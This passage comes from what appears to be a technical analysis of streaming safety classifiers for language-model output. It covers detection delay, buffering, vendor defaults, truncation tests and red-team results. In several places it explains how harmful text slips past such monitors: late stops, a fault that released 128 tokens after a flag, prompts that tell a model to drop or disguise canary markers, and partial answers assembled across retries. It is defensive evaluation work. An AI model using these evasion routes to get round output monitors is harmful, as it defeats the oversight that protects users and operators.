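Part of the delay comes before the classifier computes anything, because many systems collect several tokens and score them together. The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built evaluates tokens in batches as the model generates them. *PGuard* describes an option to score only every tenth token, which removes about 90 percent of the scoring work. If a harmful token comes just after one scoring point, the next score comes nine tokens later. The versions with a memory still process every token, so that score reflects the skipped ones too. Alibaba considers this delay acceptable because risk usually develops over phrases and passages. That is true of the recipe, but the model can generate an entire five-token door code between two scores.

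Computing the score can take anywhere from under a millisecond to about a third of a second. *Stop Early, Spend Less*, a paper from June 2026, presents probes that check a token in under a millisecond because they reuse activations the model has already computed. Yu and colleagues measured an average of 36 milliseconds per call for their sentence classifier. A model running at 80 tokens per second writes about three tokens in that time. If the judge were as slow as the one Cao and colleagues used for video, which took 322 milliseconds, the model would write about 26 tokens before the score was ready.

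Developers more often publish a classifier's overhead, which doesn't measure how long after a token its score arrives. *PGuard* reduces the output of a 122-billion-parameter model by 0.8 to 2.3 percent, and the improved classifiers that Sharma and colleagues trained after their attack programme added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. Lowering overhead can also mean that the score arrives later. One of Alibaba's optimisations lets the model keep running while the score travels from the graphics processor to the main processor. In one version of *PGuard*, this cut the loss of output from about 3 or 4 percent to between 1 and 2 percent, but the model may already be writing the next token when the score arrives.

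Another program then has to act on the score. *PGuard* sends its scores alongside the tokens and leaves the application to report, interrupt or steer the answer. If the classifier and the model run on different servers, the stop command has to cross a network. Stopping the model isn't enough, because finished tokens may still be waiting in a queue, and any that have already left the server will reach the reader.

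Some emergency stops are far slower. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. In that time, a model writing 80 tokens per second produces 2,800 tokens, enough for 14 complete recipes. But the system is meant to end training or research jobs that have gone wrong, in an environment without live internet access. How fast it must act depends on what the model could do there, and 35 seconds may be quick enough.

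### Counting the tokens that get out

These delays can be added up, like the response times of a safety instrumented function (SIF). The calculation needs six quantities:

- d, the detection delay in tokens
- b, the number of tokens in a scoring batch
- r, the model's speed in tokens per second
- t1, the time the classifier takes to compute
- t2, the time the stop takes to reach the delivery software and take effect
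- H, the size of the hold-back buffer, which keeps the latest H tokens from the reader

In the worst case, the decisive token is the first in its batch, so b − 1 more tokens arrive before the classifier starts work. The model writes another r × (t1 + t2) tokens while the classifier computes and the stop takes effect. The buffer keeps back the last H of all these tokens, which gives

tokens released after onset = max(0, d + (b − 1) + r × (t1 + t2) − H)

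Suppose that d is 20, b is 32, the model writes 80 tokens per second, and t1 and t2 together take 0.25 seconds. Without a buffer, the result is

20 + 31 + 80 × 0.25 = 71 tokens

The detection delay accounts for only 20 of the 71 tokens. Scoring every token instead of every batch of 32 would save 31 tokens, while making the classifier and the stop twice as fast would save 10.

In the recipe, harm onset is at token 61, so the customer receives everything up to token 132, partway through the list of butter, sugar, malt syrup and egg. Under the bakery's own rule, critical disclosure comes at token 140, so the stop is in time, with eight tokens to spare.

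A buffer of 71 tokens reduces the formula's result to zero. The formula counts only the tokens after the onset token, so a strict operator would buffer 72 to hold back the onset token too. At 80 tokens per second, this delays the text by 0.9 seconds. The reader notices the delay mainly at the start, because the text then appears at its normal speed. When the model has finished, the system can release the remaining text as soon as the classifier has passed it.

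A faster model changes the result even if the classifier stays the same:

| Tokens per second | Released after onset, no buffer | Last recipe token the customer receives | In time for the recipe? | Wait if a buffer holds that many tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 61 | 122 | Yes | 1.5 s |
| 80 | 71 | 132 | Yes | 0.9 s |
| 160 | 91 | 152 | No | 0.6 s |
| 320 | 131 | 192 | No | 0.4 s |

Above about 110 tokens per second, the stop comes too late to block the recipe, so an operator who switches to a faster model has to repeat the calculation even if the classifier and the recipe stay the same. With a faster model, the buffer has to hold more tokens but fills sooner, so the wait shrinks towards the 0.25 seconds that the classifier and the stop need.

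The buffer protects only against the delays the operator allowed for. If the classifier needs 60 tokens of harmful text instead of 20, the first 40 harmful tokens get past a 71-token buffer. The classifier must also process text as fast as the model writes it. At 80 tokens per second, the model writes a batch of 32 tokens in 0.4 seconds. A classifier that takes 0.5 seconds per batch falls another 0.1 seconds behind with each one. After ten batches, this adds one second, or 80 tokens, to the delay in the formula.

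### The 128-token fault

Sharma and colleagues found the delivery fault, which let through up to 128 tokens after a flag, during a programme in which 405 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the system. The fault made one report look like a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions in a subject.

In the formula, such a fault adds as many as 128 tokens to every stop, however good the classifier is. At 80 tokens per second, that is equivalent to stopping 1.6 seconds later. The total in the example rises from 71 tokens to as many as 199, so a buffer sized for 71 would let up to 128 through.

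A test of the classifier alone could not have revealed this, since the classifier had raised the flag. Sharma and colleagues conclude that attackers should test the surrounding software as well. A truncation test can also miss the problem if the evaluator cuts each answer at the flagged token and grades what is left. The evaluator should cut at the last token that a real client received, which requires recording the stream at the reader's end and comparing it with the classifier's log. The test should run under peak server load, because the formula needs worst-case times.

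A hold-back buffer can introduce a similar fault. Programs commonly send whatever is left in a buffer when they close a connection. If the stop closes the stream this way, the reader gets the tokens the buffer was meant to withhold. The software has to delete those tokens instead, and an operator should check that it still does after every update.

### Releasing only text that has passed

A fixed-length buffer releases a token once H newer ones exist, even if the classifier hasn't finished checking it. The alternative is to release text only after the classifier has passed it, so a slow or crashed classifier holds up the answer instead of letting unchecked text out. Azure's filter, by contrast, lets the request complete unfiltered when it is down.

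Yu and colleagues designed a buffer that holds back each sentence while a classifier checks it and the model writes the next one. They estimated the added delay by replaying test answers at different speeds. The average answer had 160 tokens, split into 16 pieces of about 10 tokens each.

| Arrangement | Added time at 20 to 160 tokens per second | At 320 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| One check after the complete answer | 36 ms | 36 ms |
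| Model pauses for a check after every sentence | 576 ms | 576 ms |
| Classifier checks one sentence while the model writes the next | 36 ms | 102.5 ms |

At up to 160 tokens per second, the model takes at least 62.5 milliseconds to write a 10-token sentence. Each 36-millisecond check therefore finishes before the next sentence is ready, and only the last check adds to the total time. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a sentence in about 31 milliseconds, so the classifier starts to lag. This slightly delays the answer, but the classifier still checks every sentence before the reader sees it.

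The table shows how much later an answer ends, but not how long the reader waits for its first words. At 20 tokens per second, a 10-token sentence takes half a second to write, and the reader sees none of it until it has been checked. A long sentence, or a block of code with little punctuation, would take longer.

Sentence buffering can also release harmful text before the classifier flags it. If the classifier passes the recipe's fourth sentence and flags the fifth, the reader has already seen the part about browned butter. To prevent this, the system must hold each sentence until the classifier has checked the next one too.

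In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this arrangement in a system that protects private documents when a chatbot looks them up and passes extracts to its language model. Before the model receives an extract, the system inserts random marker strings, called canaries, that do not belong in a normal answer. If a canary appears in the output, the model is copying the extract.

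The system divides the output into blocks at least as long as the longest canary, and releases a block only after searching it together with the next one. It therefore finds even a canary that spans two blocks before releasing any part of it.

An operator can guarantee zero exposure here, because the system has the exact string to search for and the detection delay has a fixed maximum. For the five-token door code, holding back four tokens and searching before each release is enough. This delays the text by a twentieth of a second at 80 tokens per second.

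The guarantee covers only the string as written, so an attacker can ask for the code backwards or with a space between the digits. Xie and colleagues found that their search for canary markers caught 98.2 percent of ordinary extraction attempts. It caught 51.8 percent when the attacker also told the model to leave the markers out, and 23.4 percent when the attacker told it to disguise its output.

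Their remedy is to run the model a second time on the same question and documents, with an added instruction to reveal the canaries. If the canaries don't appear, the user's prompt probably contains an instruction to hide them. The second run raised detection of the two evasive attacks to 94.1 and 95.6 percent. The defence needed 1.9 times as much computation on average, but answers took about as long as before.

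A canary also does not guarantee protection for the private text around it, since the model may copy a passage before reaching the marker. In one test on a medical chatbot, however, the defence cut the share of document extracts that attackers recovered from 97.4 percent to 1.6 percent, even though the system never banned the attackers it caught.

The two-block rule also works for a learned classifier, as long as the classifier reacts soon enough. With blocks of 32 tokens and a detection delay of 20 tokens, the flag always comes before the system releases the block where the harm began. The first words then appear after 64 tokens, or 0.8 seconds at 80 tokens per second, plus the time the check takes. But a learned classifier has no guaranteed maximum delay. It may take longer on a new kind of attack than on any test answer, or miss the harm, and then the buffer releases the text on schedule.

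### What commercial services do by default

Three widely used services offer a choice between holding text back and sending it at once, but they don't share a default.

| Service | Default when streaming | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Holds text until the check is over | Sends text at once and blocks later chunks after a flag |
| Azure OpenAI | Holds text until the check is over | Sends text at once and stops after a delayed flag |
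| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Sends text before checking it | Holds text until the check is over |

AWS warns that Bedrock's faster mode may show inappropriate content before the scan reaches it. That mode also cannot mask sensitive information, such as phone numbers, because masking has to replace the text before the reader sees it. For agents on Bedrock, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* lists a default check every 50 characters, or roughly a dozen tokens. A longer interval means fewer checks and larger chunks.

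With Azure's alternative, the signal to stop is guaranteed to come within about 1,000 characters of the offending content, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. The bakery's entire recipe is only about 630 characters, so a filter could meet that guarantee and the customer could still receive the whole recipe. In Microsoft's sample, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the verdict that ends the stream applies to 991 characters that the service has already sent.

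Microsoft recommends the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and suggests the faster mode for uses such as internal programming tools and creative writing. In the faster mode, Microsoft's promise to cover customers in copyright disputes might not apply to text that the filter flags only after it has been sent.

NeMo Guardrails is NVIDIA's software for adding checks to a chatbot. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives a default chunk of 200 tokens, which the reader receives before the check begins. For the 200-token recipe, the first check would start after the customer had the whole answer, including the advice about the tin. If the bakery sets the checks to run first, no unchecked text reaches the customer, but nothing appears until the model has written all 200 tokens. That takes 2.5 seconds at 80 tokens per second, and the whole recipe then arrives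 at once instead of streaming. NVIDIA's example for maximum safety uses chunks of 300 tokens.

Smaller chunks shorten the wait and the exposure, but they give the classifier less context. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, and warns that with 128-token chunks the classifier may miss violations that span two chunks. To reduce that risk, the software gives the classifier the last 50 tokens of the previous chunk along with the new one. This helps the classifier recognise the harm, but by default those 50 tokens are already on the reader's screen.

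Developers have a reason to switch off the safer modes, because held-back text arrives in visible bursts. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for programmers, treats slow streaming "in big chunks" as a fault to fix. It passes on a suggestion from users to change Azure's filter to the faster mode. With that change, a filter that always stopped text in time may become one that can be 1,000 characters late. The page also suggests a function that smooths the flow of text, which can make the bursts less noticeable while keeping the check.

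### Taking text back

If the classifier flags text after the user has received it, the application can still remove it from the screen. Microsoft advises developers who use the faster mode to build this in, and NVIDIA makes the calling application responsible for handling text the user has already received. The service only reports the problem, so if the bakery's website doesn't act on the flag, the recipe stays on the screen.

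Azure's messages include which characters a verdict covers and how far the check has progressed. A cautious developer could use the progress figure to display only text that has passed, but this would recreate the hold-back buffer inside the website. Readers would again have to wait for the filter, so the developer could just as well keep the default.

Removing harmful text after it is displayed has some value when the reader doesn't want it. A child who scrolls past an insult, or a customer who gets an offensive reply to an ordinary question, may never read it if it disappears within a second. In IEC 61511 terms, this is mitigation, and its value depends on how long the text stays visible. Removal does much less against someone who asked for the text on purpose, because it has already reached their computer by the time the website hides it.

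## How much gets out before the stop: the measurements

Sharma and colleagues ran a truncation test on the chemical-weapons classifiers they trained after their attack programme, using 10,000 answers from attempts to get past the safeguards. The complete system, with one classifier for prompts and another for answers, blocked 96.70 percent of the attempts. When only the answer classifier blocked an attempt, the team cut the answer at the first token whose score passed the threshold. A language model compared these cut answers with what a model without safeguards would write, and judged 117 of them harmful, or 1.17 percent of all attempts.

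These 117 are late stops, in which the classifier caught the answer only after critical disclosure. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the system stops most harmful answers early enough. The numbers support that conclusion, but late stops are still a large share of the failures.

### Late stops as a share of the failures

The system failed to block 330 of the 10,000 attempts. Some of those answers may have been harmless, for instance because the attack confused the model. So the attackers got harmful text in at most 330 + 117 = 447 attempts, and late stops account for at least 26 percent of the attempts that produced harmful text (117 of 447). If only half of the 330 unblocked answers were harmful, the share would be 41 percent.

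An operator who counted only blocks would therefore overlook at least a quarter of the failures. Preventing these failures would require an earlier flag or a hold-back buffer, because catching more of the answers that the classifier now misses would not affect them.

The figure of 1.17 percent also has an awkward denominator. It is a share of all attempts, including those that the prompt classifier blocked before the reader could receive a word. The appendix that describes the test does not give the number of answers that the answer classifier stopped, and the rate of late stops depends heavily on it:

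| Blocks made by the answer classifier alone | Late stops as a share of those blocks |
|---|---|
| 9,670 (all of them) | 1.2% |
| 5,000 | 2.3% |
| 2,000 | 5.9% |
| 500 | 23% |

The first row is the best case. Operators need to know this share if they run only an answer classifier, or if they worry that an attacker can reliably get past the prompt classifier. Even the correct row would be only a guide, because the answers that the blocked prompts would have produced might turn harmful sooner or later than the ones in the test.

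### What the judge and the cut leave out

The count of 117 depends on a language model's judgment. If the judge graded 5,000 cut answers and wrongly labeled 1 percent of the harmless ones harmful, about 50 of the 117 would be mistakes. The judge could also miss harmful fragments, because a fragment seems uninformative next to a complete answer even when it contains the one detail the reader lacked.

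An experiment by Alibaba's Qwen team gives an idea of how far judges can disagree. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a system that responds to a flag by going back, with a buffer of 40 tokens, and steering the model towards a safer continuation, with up to five retries, instead of ending the answer. The team then graded the finished answers to a set of jailbreak prompts. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated 85.7 percent of them safe, compared with 47.5 percent without the system. The other, a classifier called WildGuard, rated 95.7 percent safe, compared with 64.7 percent. Both judges found a large improvement, but the share of answers still rated unsafe was more than three times as high under the first judge (14.3 percent) as under the second (4.3 percent). A disagreement of that size about the truncated answers could change the count of late stops from 117 to nearly 400, or to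 about 35.

The truncation test also assumes that the text stops at the flagged token. In the earlier worked example, the 32-token batch, the classifier's computing time and the stop command together let out 51 more tokens after the flag. Suppose the classifier flags the bakery's recipe at token 100, where the sentence about the spices ends. The truncated answer names the browned butter, the cardamom and the pepper but gives no quantities, so it passes under the bakery's rule. The real customer receives everything up to token 151, including every quantity. A fault like the one that released up to 128 extra tokens would have the same effect.

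An evaluator can measure the effect of a slow stop with little extra work, because the full answers already exist and only need to be graded twice more, cut 50 and then 100 tokens after the flag. If the number of harmful answers barely rises, the operator can tolerate a slow stop. If it doubles, faster delivery software may help more than a better classifier. With a hold-back buffer, the cut moves to before the flag.

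The attacks may have been easier to catch than those of a skilled attacker. Sharma and colleagues noticed that some attacks in their held-out tests made the model write worse answers, and they suspect that the answer classifier is more likely to flag such answers. The loss of quality varies by attack. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attacks on Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's larger models, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under the other. An attack that left the quality intact might produce answers that the classifier flags later or not at all.

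### Counting a flag anywhere as a success

Most published scores for streaming classifiers don't account for timing. When Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on recorded attacks, they graded each complete answer and counted a flag at any point as a successful defence, even if it came on the last token of a full set of instructions. They note that this may understate how often attacks succeed.

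Counting every flagged answer as a success can only understate the failure rate, because a harmful answer that is never flagged is a failure under any rule, while a flagged one may have been stopped too late. On this test, the best version of the probe let through about 1.4 percent of the attacks. If late stops had added another 1.17 percentage points, as in the truncation test of the older system, the true rate would have been nearly twice as high. The classifiers and attacks were different, so the correction could be smaller or larger. It could still matter a great deal, because as a classifier gets better at eventually flagging harmful answers, late stops will make up a larger share of its remaining failures.

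*NExT-Guard* uses the same rule to compare its classifier with others. It reports an average F1 of 84.3 on harmful answers, against 77.0 for the best rival streaming classifier. A classifier that reacted only after reading each answer to the end could score the same 84.3.

For harmless answers, it is right to count any flag as an error, because a false flag ends the answer wherever it falls. But evaluators also ignore the flag's position in harmful answers, where it determines whether the flag was useful. A design that waits for more evidence, such as averaging or delay-k, therefore gets credit for raising fewer false alarms but isn't penalized for reacting more slowly.

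Live attack programmes avoid this problem because participants can submit only text that reached them. Any text released before a late stop therefore counts towards the attack's success. However, these programmes are expensive, and finding out whether the classifier missed a leak or flagged it too late requires comparing the submitted text with the classifier's log.

### How early in the answer the flag comes

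Several teams report where in the answer their classifier first reacts. Li and colleagues found that their Streaming Content Monitor had processed an average of 18 percent of an answer when it stopped the output. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10 percent of their tokens and over 80 percent within the first 30 percent.

*PGuard* reports even earlier flags, with 86.3 percent of the harmful answers its classifier detected flagged in the first tenth of the answer and 92.3 percent in the first fifth. These figures exclude the harmful answers it missed. If it missed 15 percent, it would have flagged only about 73 percent of all harmful answers in the first tenth. The analysis also used a score for every token, so the setting that skips tokens to use less compute would react slightly later.

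Yu and colleagues count sentences instead. Their classifier, SentGuard, flagged an average of 90.5 percent of harmful answers within the first two sentences across five test sets. It also wrongly flagged 7.41 percent of safe answers at some point. On a service with 100,000 answers a day, nearly all of them harmless, that rate would interrupt about 7,400 answers a day. The true number would probably be lower, because sensitive subjects are more common in safety benchmarks than in ordinary traffic.

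The averages combine test sets with very different results. On Safe-RLHF, SentGuard flagged 98.3 percent of harmful answers within two sentences but also 15.2 percent of the safe ones. On WildGuardTest, the figures were 88.7 and 4.5 percent.

An early detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a classifier that flagged every answer after its first sentence would catch all the harmful ones. On StreamSafe, a test set that Yu and colleagues built themselves, the older classifier LlamaGuard3 flagged 74.8 percent of harmful answers within two sentences, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 36.9 percent. But LlamaGuard3 also flagged 59.4 percent of the safe answers, compared with 12.6 percent for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

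The same doubt applies to one explanation for SentGuard's speed. Yu and colleagues trained one version on complete answers only and another on both complete and partial answers. On WildGuardTest, adding partial answers raised detection within two sentences from 61.3 to 88.7 percent. Yu and colleagues argue that this is more than a shift of the threshold, because detection also improved later in the answer. But lowering the threshold would also raise detection at every point. The comparison would be convincing if it reported the false-alarm rates of both versions or set both to the same rate.

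### Why position is not delay

None of these figures is a detection delay, because they all count from the start of the answer instead of the onset of harm. To convert one into the other, an evaluator needs the length of the answer and the position of the onset:

detection delay = share read × length of the answer − position of the onset

In Li and colleagues' dataset, harmful answers to harmful prompts average about 416 words. Eighteen percent of that is 75 words, or roughly 100 tokens. The published average doesn't show where the harm begins, so the delay is unknown. A stop at token 100 has a delay of 80 tokens, as long as the recipe's entire deadline, if the harm begins at token 20, and a delay of −50 tokens if it begins at token 150.

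About a third of the words were labelled harmful, and they were spread fairly evenly from beginning to end, so a rough guess is that the first 75 words would contain about 25 of them. The labels are crude, and many of those 25 would give nothing away, but a stop at 18 percent would still come after some harmful content had been released.

The length of the answer distorts the percentages even more. Yu and colleagues report what share of each answer SentGuard read before its first flag, and how many tokens of writing the stop saved. Together, these figures give an estimate of the number of tokens it had read:

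| Test set | Share of the answer read | Tokens saved | Tokens read (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.7% | 64 | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.7% | 90 | 21 |
| StreamSafe | 9.0% | 164 | 16 |
| XSTest | 7.2% | 253 | 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.7% | 451 | 22 |

The last column is approximate because it combines averages. The share read varies almost sixfold, from 4.7 to 26.7 percent, yet SentGuard seems to have reacted after about 20 tokens on every test set. The low percentages come from long answers. If a model added ten paragraphs of harmless advice to the end of each answer, the percentages would fall further, but the reader would still receive the same harmful text before the stop.

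Twenty tokens is about one sentence of the bakery's recipe, and the first secret comes 40 tokens later. A flag that early means either that the answers in these test sets turn harmful almost at once or that the classifier flags them before they contain any harm. SentGuard also reads the user's request, which may signal a harmful answer before the answer begins. To tell these cases apart, someone has to mark where the harm starts, because the share of the answer read doesn't show that.

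### Measuring from the onset of harm

The Qwen team had people mark the first harmful sentence in 813 answers. In nearly 86 percent of them, the first token that Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged fell inside the marked sentence. A flag anywhere in the sentence counts as a hit, so the figure does not show how much of the sentence got out first. It also does not show how many of the remaining 14 percent of answers were flagged too early, too late or not at all.

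The team also tested 569 samples that included the model's reasoning before the final answer. Reasoning text is looser and harder to judge, and the classifier detected the harm within the first 128 tokens in about 66.8 percent of cases. The team does not specify whether it counts those tokens from the start of the text or from the onset of harm. If it counts from the onset, 128 tokens would be well past the recipe's 80-token deadline. A flag during the reasoning comes before any exposure if the service keeps the reasoning hidden from the reader.

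*NExT-Guard*, whose annotators marked the first harmful token in each answer, comes closest to measuring delay. The paper divides that token's position by the answer's length, does the same for each classifier's first flag, and compares the two distributions. NExT-Guard's flags closely follow the distribution of the first harmful tokens, while those of Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor cluster nearer the beginning of the answer.

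A match between the distributions of harm onsets and flags doesn't show that the stops were on time. Suppose the harm begins 20 percent of the way through one answer and 80 percent of the way through another. A classifier that flags the first answer at 80 percent and the second at 20 percent would match the distribution perfectly, but it would flag the first far too late and the second far too early. The paper does not report the number of tokens between onset and flag for each answer, which would show whether each stop was on time.

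The early flags and the Qwen team's result for the same classifier can both be true, despite seeming to conflict, because the two papers judge early flags differently. The recipe's fourth sentence opens with "Unlike most bakers", and the secret, browned butter, comes a few words later. The Qwen team would count a flag on "bakers" as a hit because it falls inside the marked sentence. *NExT-Guard* would count it as premature because the secret hasn't appeared yet.

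### Foresight or keywords

*NExT-Guard* attributes the early flags to keywords, but the classifiers could also have detected where the answer was heading or relied on the user's request. The request cannot explain every case, since the paper shows examples in which Qwen3Guard-Stream raises a flag too early when given only the answer. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often this happens.

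Li and colleagues offer some evidence that a monitor can anticipate harmful content. In one of their examples, an answer begins by explaining that poaching is illegal and damaging, then turns, with the word "However", to a guide for those who want to do it anyway. Their monitor gives weight to that word before the guide begins. In general, though, it stops mostly on verbs and nouns, as expected given that its training labels mark only nouns, verbs and adjectives as harmful.

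A classifier that reacts to keywords should also stop harmless answers full of alarming words. *PGuard* includes a test of this kind, with answers from two benchmarks of harmless requests that sound dangerous, as well as ordinary chatbot conversations from WildChat:

| Classifier | Stopped harmless answers to dangerous-sounding requests | Stopped WildChat answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.45% | 1.94% |
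| Streaming Content Monitor | 6.24% | 9.06% |
| *PGuard*, six versions | 4.20–7.10% | 4.43–5.44% |
| *NExT-Guard* | 44.13% | 8.10% |

Qwen3Guard-Stream stopped fewer than one in 200 of the answers that would be expected to trigger a keyword detector, so keywords probably don't explain most of its early flags. They are a more plausible explanation for the Streaming Content Monitor's. On the dangerous-sounding requests, *NExT-Guard* did far worse than either of the classifiers it criticises, though it stopped slightly fewer WildChat answers than the Streaming Content Monitor. The comparison may be unfair, because *PGuard* had to choose *NExT-Guard*'s threshold without official settings and ran it on a different base model from the one in its main results. A stricter threshold for flagging answers would have stopped fewer harmless answers but also caught fewer harmful ones.

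Qwen3Guard-Stream may have learned a different definition of onset from the one the *NExT-Guard* annotators used. Its training labels start at the first point where a language model classifies the text so far as unsafe. An answer that opens by promising to explain how to break into a house could be labeled unsafe before it gives any instructions. The annotators looked for explicit harmful content, which comes later.

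An operator only needs to measure late stops and false alarms at the same threshold, including on harmless answers that start like harmful ones. The operator doesn't need to know whether the classifier predicted the harm before it appeared.

### Which measure to use

An operator who wants to know whether the bakery's recipe would get out needs a truncation test, preferably on text recorded at the customer's end. The other measures take less effort and help find the cause when the result is bad.

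| Measure | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flag anywhere in the answer | Whether the classifier detects the harm at all, and how many harmless answers it stops | Whether the stop came in time |
| Share of the answer read before the flag | How much writing the stop saves | How much of the text before the flag was harmful |
| Flag within the first two sentences | How soon the classifier reacts after the answer begins | How soon it reacts after the harm begins |
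| First flag inside the marked sentence | Whether it reacts in roughly the right place | What got out earlier in that sentence |
| Distribution of flags compared with onsets | Whether flags tend to come early or late overall | The delay in any single answer |
| Tokens from the marked onset to the flag | The detection delay | Whether those tokens were enough to do the harm |
| Truncation test at the flagged token | Whether the text up to the flag was already harmful | What the delivery software adds |
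| Truncation test on the text a reader received | Whether this answer did the harm | What a reader can piece together from several answers |

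## Partial answers that add up over steps and attempts

Partial answers can add up because a reader whose answer was cut off keeps the text and can ask again. The pressure vessel differs because, once the safety valve has shut, engineers can repair the control valve and let the pressure fall back to 80 bar, so the next failure starts from the same safe state as the first. A customer who learns the spices and their quantities on Monday and the amounts of butter, sugar and syrup on Tuesday has the bakery's recipe, even if both answers stopped before critical disclosure. A truncation test that grades each answer separately would pass both.

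### When every step has to succeed

Some harmful projects need many answers. The model in which Sharma and colleagues give a novice a 95, 50 or 5 percent chance per step, depending on the answer's detail, treats a scientific process as N steps that must all succeed. For the guarded system they assume full detail on 60 percent of the steps and half the detail on the rest, a deliberately generous estimate that they took from their most successful attacker. The average chance per step is then

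0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The novice's chance of completing each step is 0.95 with an unguarded model and 0.77 with safeguards, so the safeguards reduce the chance of finishing all N steps by a factor of (0.95/0.77)^N. For one step, the factor is only 1.2. For 10 steps it is about 8, and the novice's chance of finishing falls from 60 percent to 7 percent. For 50 steps it is about 36,000, and the chance falls from 8 percent to about 1 in 470,000. Sharma and colleagues drew random cases from the model and got a median factor of 100,000 for 50 steps.

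Because the per-step chance is multiplied by itself so often, the result depends heavily on what a partial answer is worth:

| Chance of completing a step with a partial answer | Average chance per step | Reduction over 10 steps | Reduction over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.59 | 117-fold | 22 billion-fold |
| 50% | 0.77 | 8-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 70% | 0.85 | 3-fold | 260-fold |
| 80% | 0.89 | 1.9-fold | 26-fold |
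| 90% | 0.93 | 1.2-fold | 2.9-fold |

The first row describes a classifier that stops the same answers so early that they are nearly worthless. Over 10 steps, that would make the safeguards about 14 times as effective as in the second row, even though the classifier catches no more answers. The lower rows describe a reader who can fill most of the gaps from textbooks or experience.

The model also assumes the steps are independent. Suppose instead that 60 percent of attackers find a method that gets full detail on every step, while the others get half the detail on every step. The average per step is still 0.77, but the reduction is only about 1.7-fold, whether the process has 10 steps or 50, because most attackers now face no obstacle. Even if only one attacker in 100 has such a method, the reduction cannot exceed 100-fold.

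Assuming independence can also understate the protection. In the attack programme, the hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. If the same 20 of the 50 steps give every attacker only half the detail, no attacker can avoid them by luck, and the reduction is (0.95/0.5)^20, or about 380,000-fold.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a later public challenge in which success on one question seemed to carry over only partly to the next. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, four answered all eight, taking an estimated 50 hours on average. Even after seven successes, the last question took at least three more hours. Across the eight questions, the answers that got through earned about 69 percent of the rubric points that an unguarded model's answers earned.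 However, the classifiers Anthropic deployed are smaller and tuned for fewer false alarms, so they may be easier to defeat.

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that novices can recover from some mistakes by asking further questions, which the model leaves out. If a novice notices each failed step and can retry it once with the same odds, the guarded chance per step rises from 0.77 to 1 − 0.23² = 0.947, and the 50-step reduction falls from 36,000-fold to 13-fold. A third try lowers it to 1.8-fold. Real retries are harder, since a failed step can waste scarce materials and the cause may be unclear, but the reduction at 50 steps is large only if most failures are final.

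### Asking again after a stop

The simplest retry is to ask the same question again. If a secret has ten equally useful pieces and each stopped answer reveals one at random, the reader will have seen an average of 1 − 0.9^n of the secret after n answers. But if every answer opens the same way and stops at the same point, the reader gets the same piece every time.

| Stopped answers | Share known, random piece each time | Share known, same opening each time |
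|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 10% |
| 7 | 52% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% |
| 22 | 90% | 10% |
| 44 | 99% | 10% |

Sharma and colleagues treated a quarter of an unguarded score as unsafe. Each answer alone scores well below that, but three random answers together pass it. The last pieces take the longest to collect because by then most new answers repeat earlier ones. Collecting all ten pieces takes 29 answers on average.

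Real answers fall somewhere between the two columns. A model tends to explain a subject in a similar order each time, which favours the operator, but its wording varies and the reader can change the question. An evaluator can find out which column is closer by joining all of one tester's stopped answers and grading them as a single text. Sharma and colleagues instead took each participant's best result on each question across all reports, and under the stricter standard nobody answered more than six of the ten questions. Their method is weaker because it does not detect two half-answers to the same question that complete each other.

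### Answers that pass every check

A reader can also learn something forbidden from answers that no classifier should stop. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure this by how much a set of answers raises the asker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question:

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

With natural logarithms, a rise from 25 to 90 percent gives a leakage of 1.15. In the experiment, a small model tried to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry with help from a larger model, while a safety classifier checked prompts and answers. The small model either asked a few ordinary-looking questions or tried to force a direct answer. With one small model, the ordinary questions leaked 0.95 on biology and set off 0.34 flags per attack, while the direct attempts leaked 0.43 and set off 1.15. Ordinary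 questions also leaked more in the other three comparisons, although one of those differences could be due to chance. Answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than carrying out a laboratory process, so the scores don't measure how much real harm the answers would allow.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove a limit on the total. If no single answer leaks more than ε on average, then k answers leak at most

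k × ε + a term for the dependence between answers

An operator who wants to keep the total leak across 20 answers below 1 can therefore allow only 0.05 per answer, even when the second term is zero. The operator can guarantee this limit by withholding answers at random. If the worst answer could leak 0.5, the system can answer only one request in ten, and honest users asking about the same subject lose nine-tenths of the benefit.

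Database researchers met the same problem earlier. *An operational architecture for privacy-by-design in public service applications* (2020) recounts a proof by Dinur and Nissim that someone who asks enough questions about random groups of records can reconstruct almost an entire database. To prevent this, the database must either add large errors to its replies, on the order of 1,000 for a million records, or limit the number of questions.

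### What a visible stop gives away

A stop also helps the asker choose the next attempt. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, estimate the number of attempts an attacker needs from the information that each reply reveals about what the attacker wants to know:

attempts = log2(1 / accepted chance of failure) / bits revealed per attempt

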